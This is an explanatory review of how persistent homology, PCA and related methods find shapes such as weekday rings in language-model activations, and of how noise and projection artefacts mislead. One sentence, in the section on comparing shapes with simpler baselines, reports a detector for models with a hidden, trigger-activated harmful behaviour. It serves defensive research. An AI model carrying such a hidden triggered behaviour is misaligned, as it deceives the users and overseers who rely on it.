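# What topological and manifold methods have revealed about learned representations

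## What an activation is, and what would count as finding its shape

Topological and manifold methods describe the shape of a set of points. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, apply them to the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Used as coordinates, these numbers place each input at a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the points sometimes form recognisable shapes. In the best-known example, from language models, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Other studies report helices for numbers and curved lines for character counts. Neuroscientists have found a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in the activity of grid cells, which animals are thought to use for navigation.

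The meaning of such a figure is less settled. A circle on a plot may come from the plotting method or from how people write about weekdays, or it may be something the network uses when it calculates that two days after Friday is Sunday.

### From one token to a cloud of points

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes an activation, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 entries.

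Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share a running vector at each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a sum. After two layers the residual stream is

h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself, each A is the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and each M is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector in place. Layers only ever add. So a piece of information written early can stay in the stream long afterwards, whether or not any later layer has a use for it.

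One activation is a single point, so it has no shape. To get a shape, researchers run the model on many inputs and collect the activations into a cloud. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) recorded the activation at the last token of 49,678 excerpts of web text, each exactly 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a weekday. Many studies then simplify the cloud by replacing all the activations for "Monday", for example, with their average, called the centroid. Doing this for every weekday leaves seven points.

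Averaging is useful but risky because it removes most of what varies from sentence to sentence. Bassi and Tomar (2026) use centroids themselves in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, but they point out that a neat curve of averages does not show that single tokens lie near the curve. The tokens could form several clumps whose mean happens to fall in the right place. The weekday ring has a related weakness, since researchers fitted it through seven averages. When Gupta and colleagues looked at individual excerpts, they found seven clusters of points, with the arcs between them empty.

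A description of a representation's shape must also specify the token and layer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They could recover a circle of months across the layers at the token "August", but at the last token of the question, where the model forms its answer, they could not do so reliably until layers 22 to 25.

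### Topology and geometry

Geometry concerns distances and angles, while topology concerns the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing. These include the number of pieces, loops and enclosed voids it has. Mathematicians call these counts Betti numbers.

A circle drawn on paper and a loop of string crumpled in a fist have the same topology, because each is one piece with one loop, even though hardly any distances in one match those in the other. Cutting a one-degree gap in the circle changes its topology, because the remaining arc can be straightened into a line, which has no loop. Yet the distances between the remaining points stay the same, and for a circle of radius 1 the cut ends are only 0.017 apart.

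Activations come as separate points, which makes their shape harder to define. Seven centroids are strictly seven separate pieces, and they form a ring only once we choose how close two points must be to count as neighbours. Persistent homology, the main topological method in this literature, covers every such distance and records the results as a barcode, with one bar for each piece, loop or void.

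Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, compare geometric and topological descriptions of representations in brains and artificial networks. The table of all pairwise distances describes the geometry. Replacing each distance with a yes or no (neighbours or not) gives a graph that describes the topology. They argue for discarding this much information because measurement noise makes very small distances unreliable, while differences among large distances may be quirks of one brain or one training run, with no bearing on what the system computes. They concede that a hard cut-off can discard too much, and their own method keeps the intermediate distances.

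Strictly, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does. Interpretability researchers use the word loosely for any smooth curve or low-dimensional surface that activations lie near.

### The instruments

We can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly, so most pictures of these shapes come from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The pictures plot the points along two or three of these directions. Because PCA depends only on spread, data sets with different shapes can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with three data sets: a single round cloud, a group of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

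A linear probe is a linear model trained to read a property from activations. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If it correctly predicts the weekday on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. This doesn't show whether any later layer uses the information, and Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, not to settle them. They also recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control, to see how much of its accuracy remains.

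The linear representation hypothesis made such tools popular. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two claims, that each concept lies along a single direction and that an activation is a sparse sum of such directions, with only a few present at a time. A circle conflicts only with the first claim, because it needs a plane, which takes two directions, but a vector in that plane can still be one term in a sparse sum. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on this hypothesis. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once.

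Unlike these instruments, which only observe, activation patching intervenes in the model's computation. Researchers run the model on one input, copy part of an activation, insert it into a run on another input and watch the output. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the layer-18 activation from the sum "6+8=" into questions about months. They expected "February", since 14 is two more than 12. Across months, weekdays and hours, swaps of this kind produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on month questions without patching.

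### Five tests for a reported shape

The evidence for a shape should first be stronger than the result from a null model, which is data without the claimed structure put through the same analysis. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the day returned brain regions that tracked the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from neural networks, in which probes, SAEs and even causal methods produced plausible findings on networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe had some success in reading the sentiment of film reviews from an untrained version of BERT, an early language model. This is possible because an untrained network still passes on its input in scrambled form.

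Whether a shape counts as found depends heavily on which null the researchers choose. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used two nulls to study two-digit arithmetic in three models. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times to test whether a concept's centroids differ by more than chance. They also compared each named shape with a smooth cubic curve, and generally accepted the shape only if the data favoured it by a factor of about 150. Of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, 89% passed the shuffle test. Passing it shows only that a concept is readable, so a claim about a helix or a circle needs the comparison with the curve.

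Evidence for a shape is stronger when independent methods and other models show the same thing. *Context Is King* (2026) measures how closely the distances between concepts match those of an ideal ring whose order the prompt imposes. Across eight models, this score correlated with the tidiness of the ring under PCA (a rank correlation of 0.93) and with the models' accuracy at naming neighbours on the ring (0.83). A probe and a topological measure also agreed. The correlation with accuracy is the most valuable evidence, because the other methods all use the same activations and so can share the same errors, but eight models is a small sample. Bassi and Tomar found that agreement between models can depend on the feature. In all three of their models, the centroids for the depth of nested brackets lay close to a single line. The centroids for the row number in a table needed only one dimension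 in the middle layers of one model, but three or four in the other two.

Predicting the shape in advance matters because a researcher can choose the layer, the token, the prompts and the pair of principal components, and some combination may well show a loop. Engels and colleagues plotted the components that showed their circles most clearly. But they also scored their groups of SAE directions by a fixed formula, and days, months and years were among the highest. They cite a stronger case, in which Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random process with hidden states. Shai and colleagues worked out beforehand that the activations should form a particular fractal, and then found it.

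The fourth test is whether changing the shape changes the output as predicted. The change must match a prediction because damage to any busy part of an activation makes answers worse. Bassi and Tomar swapped the three main directions of their centroids between tokens, and a probe lost at least 28 times as much accuracy as when they swapped three random directions. The random swap is a good control, but, as they acknowledge, they measured the probe and not what the model went on to write. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) comes closer to testing the output. It fits one curve to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and another to its answer probabilities, and finds that distances along the first closely track distances along the second, and do so better than straight-line distances between activations. A negative result is harder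 to interpret, because if the output stays the same after an intervention, the model may not use the shape, or a redundant pathway may have taken over.

The last step is to compare the shape with something simpler, because a shape can be real, replicated and causally active and still add little to what a probe or a plain average already gives. Kumar and colleagues found that the shape was a more compact description than the probe's but less effective to intervene on. Intervening on the directions that a shape occupies, five at most, kept about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions the probe had found, a median of nine. In safety work, simple methods can perform very well. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models with a hidden harmful behaviour that uses only the difference between two average activations. It separated triggered from ordinary prompts with a score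 above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Few shapes pass several such tests at once. Kumar and colleagues checked, on the same data, whether a concept is readable, whether it has a definite shape, whether the shape belongs to that concept, and whether the output depends on it. Of 1,330 cases, 46 passed all four checks. Most earlier work has no equivalent of the third check. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final digit, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the final digit may really be the shape of that smaller product. When the researchers removed such related concepts from the activations, the evidence for the shape grew in 19% of cases and shrank or stayed the same in the rest. They call the count of 46 conservative because a case had to meet every threshold. The count also depends on which related concepts they listed.

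### Where a shape can come from

Some shapes come from the analysis method. Dyer and Kording discuss a demonstration by Shinn, who applied PCA to signals that change smoothly over time or space. The components were waves even though the data did not oscillate, and plotting two waves against each other easily produces an arc or a loop.

Others come from the statistics of the training data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that a model that learns only these co-occurrences will arrange the months in a loop. They find this loop in large language models and also in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which assign each word one fixed vector and do no calendar arithmetic.

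The third possible origin is the model's own computation: training shapes the activations in a certain way because later layers work with that shape.

A circle produced by the method itself would not be evidence about the model, so this explanation competes with the other two. Those two can both be true, because word statistics explain how a circle got into the network and the computational account concerns what the network does with it. Karkada and colleagues also see no conflict, and suggest that models may use these same circles for modular addition, in which sums wrap around at the end of a cycle. Some of the confusion comes from the word "representation". *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept across several disciplines, starts from its loosest sense, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects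 behaviour. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents excitement. A circle inherited from word statistics is a representation of at least this kind, and whether it is more than that depends on what the later layers do with it.

Researchers can test the statistical account by changing the training text, and the computational account by changing the activations of a trained model. Evidence for one account doesn't establish the other. In Llama, for example, the activations at the month's own token form a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that to add six months to August, the model adds 6 to 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only then converts the sum to February.

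## Persistent homology: how loops are measured and why high dimension hides them

A plot of the weekday circle depends on which two or three directions a researcher chooses to show. Persistent homology avoids this choice by using only the distances between points. Researchers have applied it to networks that do modular addition, to rings whose order is set by a prompt, and to whole clouds of activations. It works well on points in a plane, but in thousands of dimensions modest noise makes all distances nearly equal, and the signal from a real loop can become too weak to distinguish from loops that arise by chance.

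### Joining points at a growing distance

The usual construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex. Choose a distance r and draw an edge between any two points that lie at most r apart. Wherever three points all have edges to one another, fill in the triangle. Wherever four do, fill in the solid tetrahedron, and continue in the same way for larger sets. In the definition that Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, use, a set of points x₀, …, xₖ belongs to the complex exactly when

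d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ r for all i and j.

As r grows from zero, the complex changes from separate points into one solid block without holes. Raising r adds edges and triangles and never removes any, so the complexes form a nested sequence, called a filtration, and we can follow each hole through it. The scale at which a hole appears is its birth, the scale at which it fills in is its death, and its bar in the barcode runs from birth to death.

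At any one scale, the Betti number for loops, b₁, is the number of independent closed paths along the edges minus the number that the triangles fill. A connected network of V points and E edges has E − V + 1 independent closed paths.

### Seven points on a circle, and six

If the seven weekdays are spaced equally on a circle of radius 1, each point lies 0.868 from its neighbours, 1.564 from the points two steps away and 1.950 from those three steps away. When r reaches 0.868, seven edges appear and form a ring. There is then 7 − 7 + 1 = 1 independent closed path and there are no triangles, so b₁ is 1. At 1.564, seven more edges and seven triangles appear. There are now 14 − 7 + 1 = 8 independent closed paths, and the triangles fill seven of them, leaving one loop around the Möbius band that the triangles form. At 1.950 every pair of points has an edge, and the new triangles fill the remaining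 loop. The barcode therefore has a single loop, from 0.868 to 1.950.

With six points, the distances are 1, 1.732 and 2. The loop lasts from 1 to 1.732, when each point becomes connected to every other point except the one opposite. The resulting 12 edges and eight triangles form an octahedron. Seven of the triangles are enough to fill every loop, and the eighth closes the surface around a void. So the barcode contains a void between 1.732 and 2, even though the six points lie in a plane.

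This is a general property of the construction. In *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, Adamaszek and Adams (2015) proved that the complex of a full circle turns into a three-dimensional sphere as r grows, then a five-dimensional one, and so on until it fills in. *The persistent homology of cyclic graphs* (Adams, Coldren and Willmot, 2018) gives the rule for finite samples. For equally spaced points, the shape of the complex depends on the fraction of the circle that the longest permitted edge spans, and voids appear when that fraction is exactly one third. By this rule, twelve equally spaced months produce three false voids when r is between 1.732 and 1.932. A void found in a small ring of centroids is therefore weak evidence for a sphere or a torus until someone has run the same analysis on a plain ring of the same size.

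The Čech complex avoids the false void in this example. It fills in a set of points only when balls of radius r around all of them share a point, so it has the same holes as the union of the balls. But Adams and colleagues note that it requires a prohibitive amount of computation in high-dimensional space, whereas Vietoris–Rips needs only pairwise distances. Even with Vietoris–Rips, the time the traditional algorithm takes to find loops grows in the worst case with the ninth power of the number of points, so doubling the points can make it take 512 times as long. This is one reason to work with centroids or subsamples.

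### Bars for pieces measure spacing

The bars for separate pieces, called 0-dimensional bars, are simpler to interpret. They all begin at zero, and one ends each time a new edge connects two pieces, but not when the edge joins points already in the same piece.

Kruskal's algorithm uses the same rule to build a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points. It considers edges from shortest to longest and keeps an edge only if it connects two separate pieces. The deaths of the 0-dimensional bars are therefore exactly the edge lengths of the tree, as You, Jang and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* With n points there are n − 1 such deaths, and one piece lasts forever. In the weekday ring, six of the seven edges of length 0.868 end a bar each, and the seventh connects two points already in the same piece,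 so it starts the loop. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) proves the same theorem and warns that all the values halve if the scale is the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points.

These bars measure the gaps between neighbouring points. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that their lengths are also the distances at which single-linkage clustering, a much older method, merges its clusters. If activations double in length from one layer to the next and keep their shape, every bar doubles too. A change in 0-dimensional bars across layers may therefore reflect only a change in scale or density, which a researcher could measure directly.

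The tree also shows which points are connected, and You and colleagues use this while ignoring the lengths. To compare two networks on the same n inputs, they count the edges that the two trees share and divide by n − 1. Across vision and language models, this overlap generally rose with model capacity, even after correcting for chance. When they also required the shared edges to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. This fits Lin and Kriegeskorte's argument that exact distances may be specific to one training run.

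### How long a bar has to be

Random points also form loops, so a bar's length means little without a standard of comparison. The weekday loop's bar has a length of 1.08 and a death-to-birth ratio of 2.25. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, recommend the ratio, which stays the same if all distances grow tenfold. The ratio is also less sensitive to outliers, because a few stray points can form a wide loop with a long bar, but the gaps between them are also wide, so the ratio stays low.

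The ratio depends on the number of points. Twelve equally spaced months have a ratio of 3.35, though their circle is no rounder than the weekday circle.

Bobrowski and Škraba also found a regularity in the noise. They computed the ratios for random points from many distributions, for patches of photographs and for audio recordings. After they took the logarithm twice and shifted the result, the ratios of the noise bars followed the same curve in every case. They conjectured that this holds generally. If it does, each bar can have a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a ratio at least as large. *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles* (Bobrowski and Škraba, 2026) proves a related result, that the largest ratio among noise loops, divided by log n / log log n, approaches a constant that depends on the dimension of the space but not on how the points are distributed.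 The proof covers a broad class of distributions and the Čech complex, and they expect something similar for Vietoris–Rips.

Neither result helps much with weekday centroids, because both describe what happens as the number of points grows in a space of fixed dimension, and the weekday data has only seven points in 4,096 dimensions. The p-value method also estimates its shift from the average over all the loops in the barcode, and a clean weekday ring has only one loop. For rings this small, researchers have to simulate their own null model.

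### What the stability theorem guarantees

Persistent homology is considered robust because of a stability theorem. If no distance between two points changes by more than ε, the bars before and after can be paired so that no birth or death differs by more than ε, and only bars of length 2ε or less can appear or disappear. In Chazal and colleagues' version, the "bottleneck" distance between two barcodes is at most twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how far two sets of points are from having the same pairwise distances. The weekday loop's bar is 1.08 long, so the loop survives if every distance changes by less than 0.54.

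The theorem doesn't guarantee that a bar corresponds to a hole in the underlying shape. The bar for the false void in the six-point ring is 0.27 long, so it too survives any change below 0.13. Separate theorems by Hausmann and Latschev, which Chazal and colleagues summarise, give conditions for recovering the true shape. The points must lie close enough to the shape and cover it well enough, and r must be small enough, but how small depends on the shape the researcher is trying to find.

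A second gap matters more for neural networks. The theorem limits the effect of changes in distances, but in 4,096 dimensions a tiny change to every coordinate can add up to a large change in distance.

### Noise in 4,096 dimensions

Place the weekday ring in a space with as many dimensions as the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate of every point. That is a twentieth of the circle's radius. But each point now moves by about 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2, more than three times the radius, and almost all of this movement is at right angles to the plane of the circle. If two points were originally a distance δ apart, the average of their new squared distance D² is

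E[D²] = δ² + 2σ²d = δ² + 20.5

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) derive this formula in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. Every squared distance grows by the same amount on average, so the differences between the distances themselves shrink.

| Points on the ring | Distance without noise | Typical distance with noise | Effect when edges appear |
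|---|---|---|---|
| One step apart | 0.868 | 4.61 | The loop begins |
| Two steps apart | 1.564 | 4.79 | Triangles appear, the loop remains |
| Three steps apart | 1.950 | 4.93 | The loop fills in |

The loop now appears at about 4.61 and disappears at 4.93, so its death-to-birth ratio has fallen from 2.25 to 1.07. This doesn't contradict the stability theorem, because some distances have changed by 3.7 and the original bar was only 1.08 long, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

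At this level of noise the ring is faint but probably still detectable. Individual distances scatter around the values in the table with a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the loop persists over a range of 0.32. A comparison with pure noise of the same size could well detect the loop, even though a fixed threshold for the ratio would discard it. Doubling the noise to 0.1 per coordinate makes detection much harder, because the gap between the first and last rows shrinks to 0.17 and the scatter grows to 0.10.

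Averaging reduces the added 20.5. If a centroid is the mean of m activations with independent noise, the addition shrinks by a factor of m. Gupta and colleagues had about 7,000 excerpts per weekday, which would reduce it to 0.003. This may partly explain why rings are easier to find among centroids than among single activations, although real variation between sentences is unlikely to be independent noise.

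Damrich and colleagues used larger samples to test the effect of dimension. They placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1, embedded it in spaces of 2 to 50 dimensions, and added noise to every coordinate. Their score was the gap between the longest and second-longest loop bars, divided by the length of the longest. They set the score to zero if every ratio was below 1.25, so the noisy weekday ring above would have scored zero.

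The way the loop disappeared depended on the dimension. In two dimensions, noise pushed some points into the middle of the circle, and the hole filled in early. In 20 dimensions, the middle stayed empty, but the loop was born later because noise had lengthened the gaps between neighbours. In 50 dimensions, births and deaths both occurred at larger distances, and the true loop could no longer be distinguished from the false ones. With noise of 0.25 per coordinate, the loop could not be detected using ordinary distances from about 30 dimensions upwards. In 50 dimensions, noise of about 0.2 was enough to hide it. By the formula above, the noise adds 3.75 to the squared distances in the first case and 4 in the second. The squared diameter of the circle is also 4, so the loop was lost when the noise became about as large as the circle. The noise in the weekday example adds five times as much,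 and that ring remains visible only because it has so few points, each far from its neighbours.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory for a fixed number of points as the dimension d goes to infinity. All distances approach √(2σ²d), so the points move towards the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. All edges of a regular simplex appear at the same scale, so the Vietoris–Rips complex fills in at once and never has a loop. For noisy data, they prove that loop bars keep a bounded length while their births and deaths grow like √d, so the length of a bar relative to its death goes to zero. The Čech complex of a regular simplex's corners does have holes, whose bars get longer as the dimension rises, and their formula gives loops with a death-to-birth ratio of 1.15 from noise alone. Nearly equal distances also affect plots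 made by metric multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a plane to preserve their distances. According to *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026), a large noisy sample comes out as a disc with points concentrated at its edge, which a reader could easily take for a ring.

### Distances along a graph of neighbours

Although noise makes all distances similar, a point's nearest neighbours still tend to come from its own part of the circle. Damrich and colleagues therefore link each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure distances within that graph. Using the shortest path through the graph gave only a modest improvement. They suspect that a single stray edge across the circle acts as a shortcut and destroys the loop. The two measures they recommend are based on random walks, which use all the edges at once.

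The first is effective resistance, a term from electrical networks. Let H(i,j) be the average number of steps that a random walker needs to get from point i to point j. The uncorrected version adds H(i,j) and H(j,i) and divides by the sum of all the points' edge counts. In a large graph this comes to depend only on how many edges i and j have themselves, so the corrected version subtracts that part:

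R(i,j) = [H(i,j) + H(j,i)] / vol − 1/kᵢ − 1/kⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ/(kᵢkⱼ)

where vol is the sum of the edge counts, kᵢ is the number of edges at point i, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The second measure is diffusion distance. It compares where a walker is likely to be after t steps from i with where it is likely to be after t steps from j. Damrich and colleagues prove that the two are closely related, since corrected effective resistance is a sum of squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest times. Both count as spectral distances because they can be computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.

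On the noisy circle, both spectral distances still found the loop at noise levels and dimensions where ordinary distances failed. They also did better on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where biology indicates how many loops to expect. The malaria data, for example, should contain two loops, one for the parasite's replication in red blood cells and one for its passage between humans and mosquitoes. Both spectral distances found them, with scores above 0.9, while the correlation distance normally used for these data did not. None of the methods in the comparison falsely detected a persistent loop on a sphere.

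Damrich and colleagues report most of this remedy's limits. In tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, the spectral distances eventually failed too, though they worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as ordinary distances did. On a torus, effective resistance was no better than ordinary distance, and diffusion distance was worse, until the team sampled the surface more densely. Some of the persistent loops in the cell data looked wrong when the team traced them through the points. They also have no proof that the method works. For language models, seven centroids are too few to make a useful graph, so the method suits clouds of single activations better than rings of averages.

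A simpler remedy is to apply PCA first and compute the barcode from the leading components. Hiraoka and colleagues study a version that rescales the components to equal spread, and prove that it keeps the error in the barcode bounded as the dimension grows. But their proof also shows that the barcode of the reduced data approaches that of reduced pure noise, so the remedy does not recover the original shape in that limit. Damrich and colleagues had more success with PCA at moderate dimensions, where it matched effective resistance on the circle. This success depended on keeping the right number of components, which nobody knows beforehand for real activations. Keeping too many let noise back in, and keeping too few cut off part of the shape.

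### Different shapes with the same Betti numbers

Even a perfect barcode leaves out a lot of information, including which label belongs to which point. A ring that runs Monday, Friday, Wednesday, Sunday has the same barcode as one in calendar order if the points are in the same places, so researchers have to check the order separately.

Quite different shapes can also have the same Betti numbers. A torus has one piece, two independent loops (one around the tube, one around the central hole) and one void inside the tube. A sphere with two circles attached at a point has the same counts. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) compares this second shape to the cartoon character's head. Yet neuroscientists have used these counts to identify a torus, and a torus is also one of the shapes proposed for the representations in networks that learn modular addition.

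The two shapes differ in how their loops relate to the void. On the torus, the two loops together sweep out the surface that encloses it, while the circles attached to the sphere play no part in forming the sphere's surface. Cohomology, a companion theory to homology, makes this difference precise. It represents each loop by a function that counts how often a path goes round it. An operation called the cup product combines two such functions into one that assigns numbers to surfaces. For the torus, the result is nonzero. For the sphere with circles, it is zero because both functions can be set to zero everywhere on the sphere. The cup-length is the largest number of such functions, of dimension one or higher, whose product is nonzero. It is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with circles. *Persistent Cup-Length* (2021) extends cup-length to filtrations and gives an example of two filtrations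 with identical barcodes but different cup-lengths.

Ivshina and colleagues wrote the first practical implementation. On samples from the two shapes, the barcodes had the same long bars, but only the torus had a range of scales with cup-length 2. They then added noise to a torus in three dimensions with a tube radius of 2. The method detected the torus in every trial up to a noise level of 0.2. At 0.3, it never detected the torus when they computed the barcode from 150 selected points, but it did in 80% of trials with 250 points.

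Ivshina and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats' grid cells. There were 27 cases, each a group of cells recorded in one condition, such as foraging or sleep. In 2022 Gardner and colleagues had reported the bars of a torus in 24 of them. Ivshina and colleagues confirmed cup-length 2 in 17 of the 27. Two of the other ten had all the right bars, but the void appeared only after the longest loop had filled in, so the void and that loop never existed at the same scale. The remaining eight had noisy barcodes, possibly because of small numbers of cells, mixed cell types or the subsampling, so they are not good evidence against a torus.

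The theorem that links cup-length 2 to a torus assumes that the points come from a closed surface with two distinguishable sides, but the method does not test this assumption. Surfaces with two or more handles also have cup-length 2, and can be told apart from a torus only by counting loops, since they have four or more and a torus has two.

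## Shapes that come from the method, not the model

Many of the circles reported in language models first appeared in PCA plots, and PCA can produce arches and loops from data that contain neither. This happens when points close together in some order, such as neighbouring dates, layers or training steps, have similar vectors, and points further apart have less similar ones. Such smoothness is very common, so a curve in a PCA plot is weak evidence until someone has compared it with a PCA plot of smooth but otherwise random data.

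### Why smooth data produce waves

PCA can be computed from a table of similarities alone. To build this table, K, we subtract the average from every point, then take the inner product of each pair (multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results). The positions of the points along a principal component form an eigenvector of K, a list of numbers v that multiplication by K only rescales: Kv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is proportional to the variance along that component.

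Suppose n points lie on a ring and their similarity depends only on how many steps separate them. Moving every label one step round the ring leaves K unchanged. Waves suit such a table, because a sine wave shifted by one step is just a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. For point j, the components are

cos(2πkj/n) and sin(2πkj/n), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

How similarity falls with separation affects only how much variance each frequency has. The sine and cosine of one frequency have equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

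On an open line, the end points have neighbours on one side only, so the argument holds only approximately. The components are still close to waves, but each frequency now occurs once. Along the line, the first component completes about half a cycle, the second a full cycle, and the third a cycle and a half. Plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other gives a Lissajous curve, which may be an arch, a zigzag or a set of crossing loops. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows a trained network in which the first two components both have frequency 35 and form a circle, while the first and third, with frequencies 35 and 8, form a Lissajous curve.

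In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) took a vector of 50 random levels, each repeated five times, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA of the copies gave sines and cosines, though the original vector had no wave in it. Shinn (2023), whose paper Dyer and Kording discuss, calls such components phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) notes that noise and small misalignments between observations can also cause them. Typically each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Methods that look specifically for rotation can also produce false patterns. Dyer and Kording cite a reanalysis in which jPCA, a technique for extracting rotations from brain recordings, found rotations that did not exist.

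### How a straight line becomes a horseshoe

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed votes by the 401 members of the US House of Representatives who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls in 2005. They defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed. When they applied multidimensional scaling, which is equivalent to PCA when the distances are straight-line distances, each party formed a horseshoe.

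To explain this, they imagined members evenly spaced along a line from left to right, at positions x between 0 and 1. With exact distances, multidimensional scaling would return the line. But large distances in such data are less trustworthy than small ones, so they replaced each distance d with 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which is close to d when d is small and levels off as d grows. They proved that with many members the first two components are approximately

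sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The first rises along most of the line. The second is low at both ends and high in the middle, which bends the line into a horseshoe. The reason is that levelling off brings the two extremes too close together. Their dissimilarity is only 1.6 times that between an extreme and the centre, and a straight line would need a factor of two.

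The order of members along the horseshoe mostly agreed with two published ratings of how liberal they were, although it separated two groups of fairly liberal Republicans who had voted differently from each other. Only the bend had no political meaning. Concepts with an order but no cycle, such as sizes from tiny to huge, could form an arch in activations for the same reason. An arch whose ends come close together is easy to mistake for a circle with a gap.

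### Random walks

A random walk has no plan at all, since each step adds an independent random vector to the current position. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA nevertheless turns it into smooth curves. If the walk has many steps n, and far more dimensions than steps, its position on component k at time t is

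√(2λₖ/n) · cos(πkt/n)

and component k holds a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

The quantity s = cos(πt/n) falls steadily from 1 to −1 during the walk, and the first three components are, up to scale, s, 2s² − 1 and 4s³ − 3s. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola, so the walk looks like an arch. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. The walk reaches the crossing point after one sixth of its steps and again after five sixths, although in the full space two thirds of the walk lies between those two positions.

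The formula closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the about 25 million parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as it trained. In the middle of training, the plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, as it would if the parameters were also drifting in a constant direction. ResNet-50 was certainly learning, but the resemblance means that the arch would have appeared even if it hadn't been. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post on the effect, describes a 2016 paper that plotted training this way and found oscillations that were hard to explain. It also describes a 1994 book on human genetics with similar periodic patterns.

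The same mistake is possible with the residual stream because layers only add to it. Even if the additions were unrelated to one another, a plot of one token's activations from the first layer to the last could form an arch. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* plots random walks in up to 500 dimensions. It also describes layer-by-layer plots that people had interpreted as two processes, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers. A random walk produces both patterns, the first as a half wave and the second as a full wave.

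A commenter on the post suggested a permutation test, which shuffles the data to break its correlations and checks whether the original eigenvalues are unusually large. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so a pure random walk would easily pass the test. A better null model for a trajectory is a set of random walks with steps of the same size.

### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP are two popular ways to draw high-dimensional data on a page. Unlike PCA, they are not projections. They largely give up on large distances and try to keep neighbours together.

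t-SNE converts the distances from each point to the others into probabilities of picking them as neighbours, adjusting the scale for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the page to make the probabilities computed from their new positions match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart.

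Near neighbours in the data therefore tend to stay close together, but the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. Adjusting the scale for each point makes dense and sparse regions look alike. Either method can also break a ring where the points are sparse, and the picture can change with the number of neighbours and the starting positions. Seven centroids are too few for either method because they have hardly any neighbourhoods to preserve.

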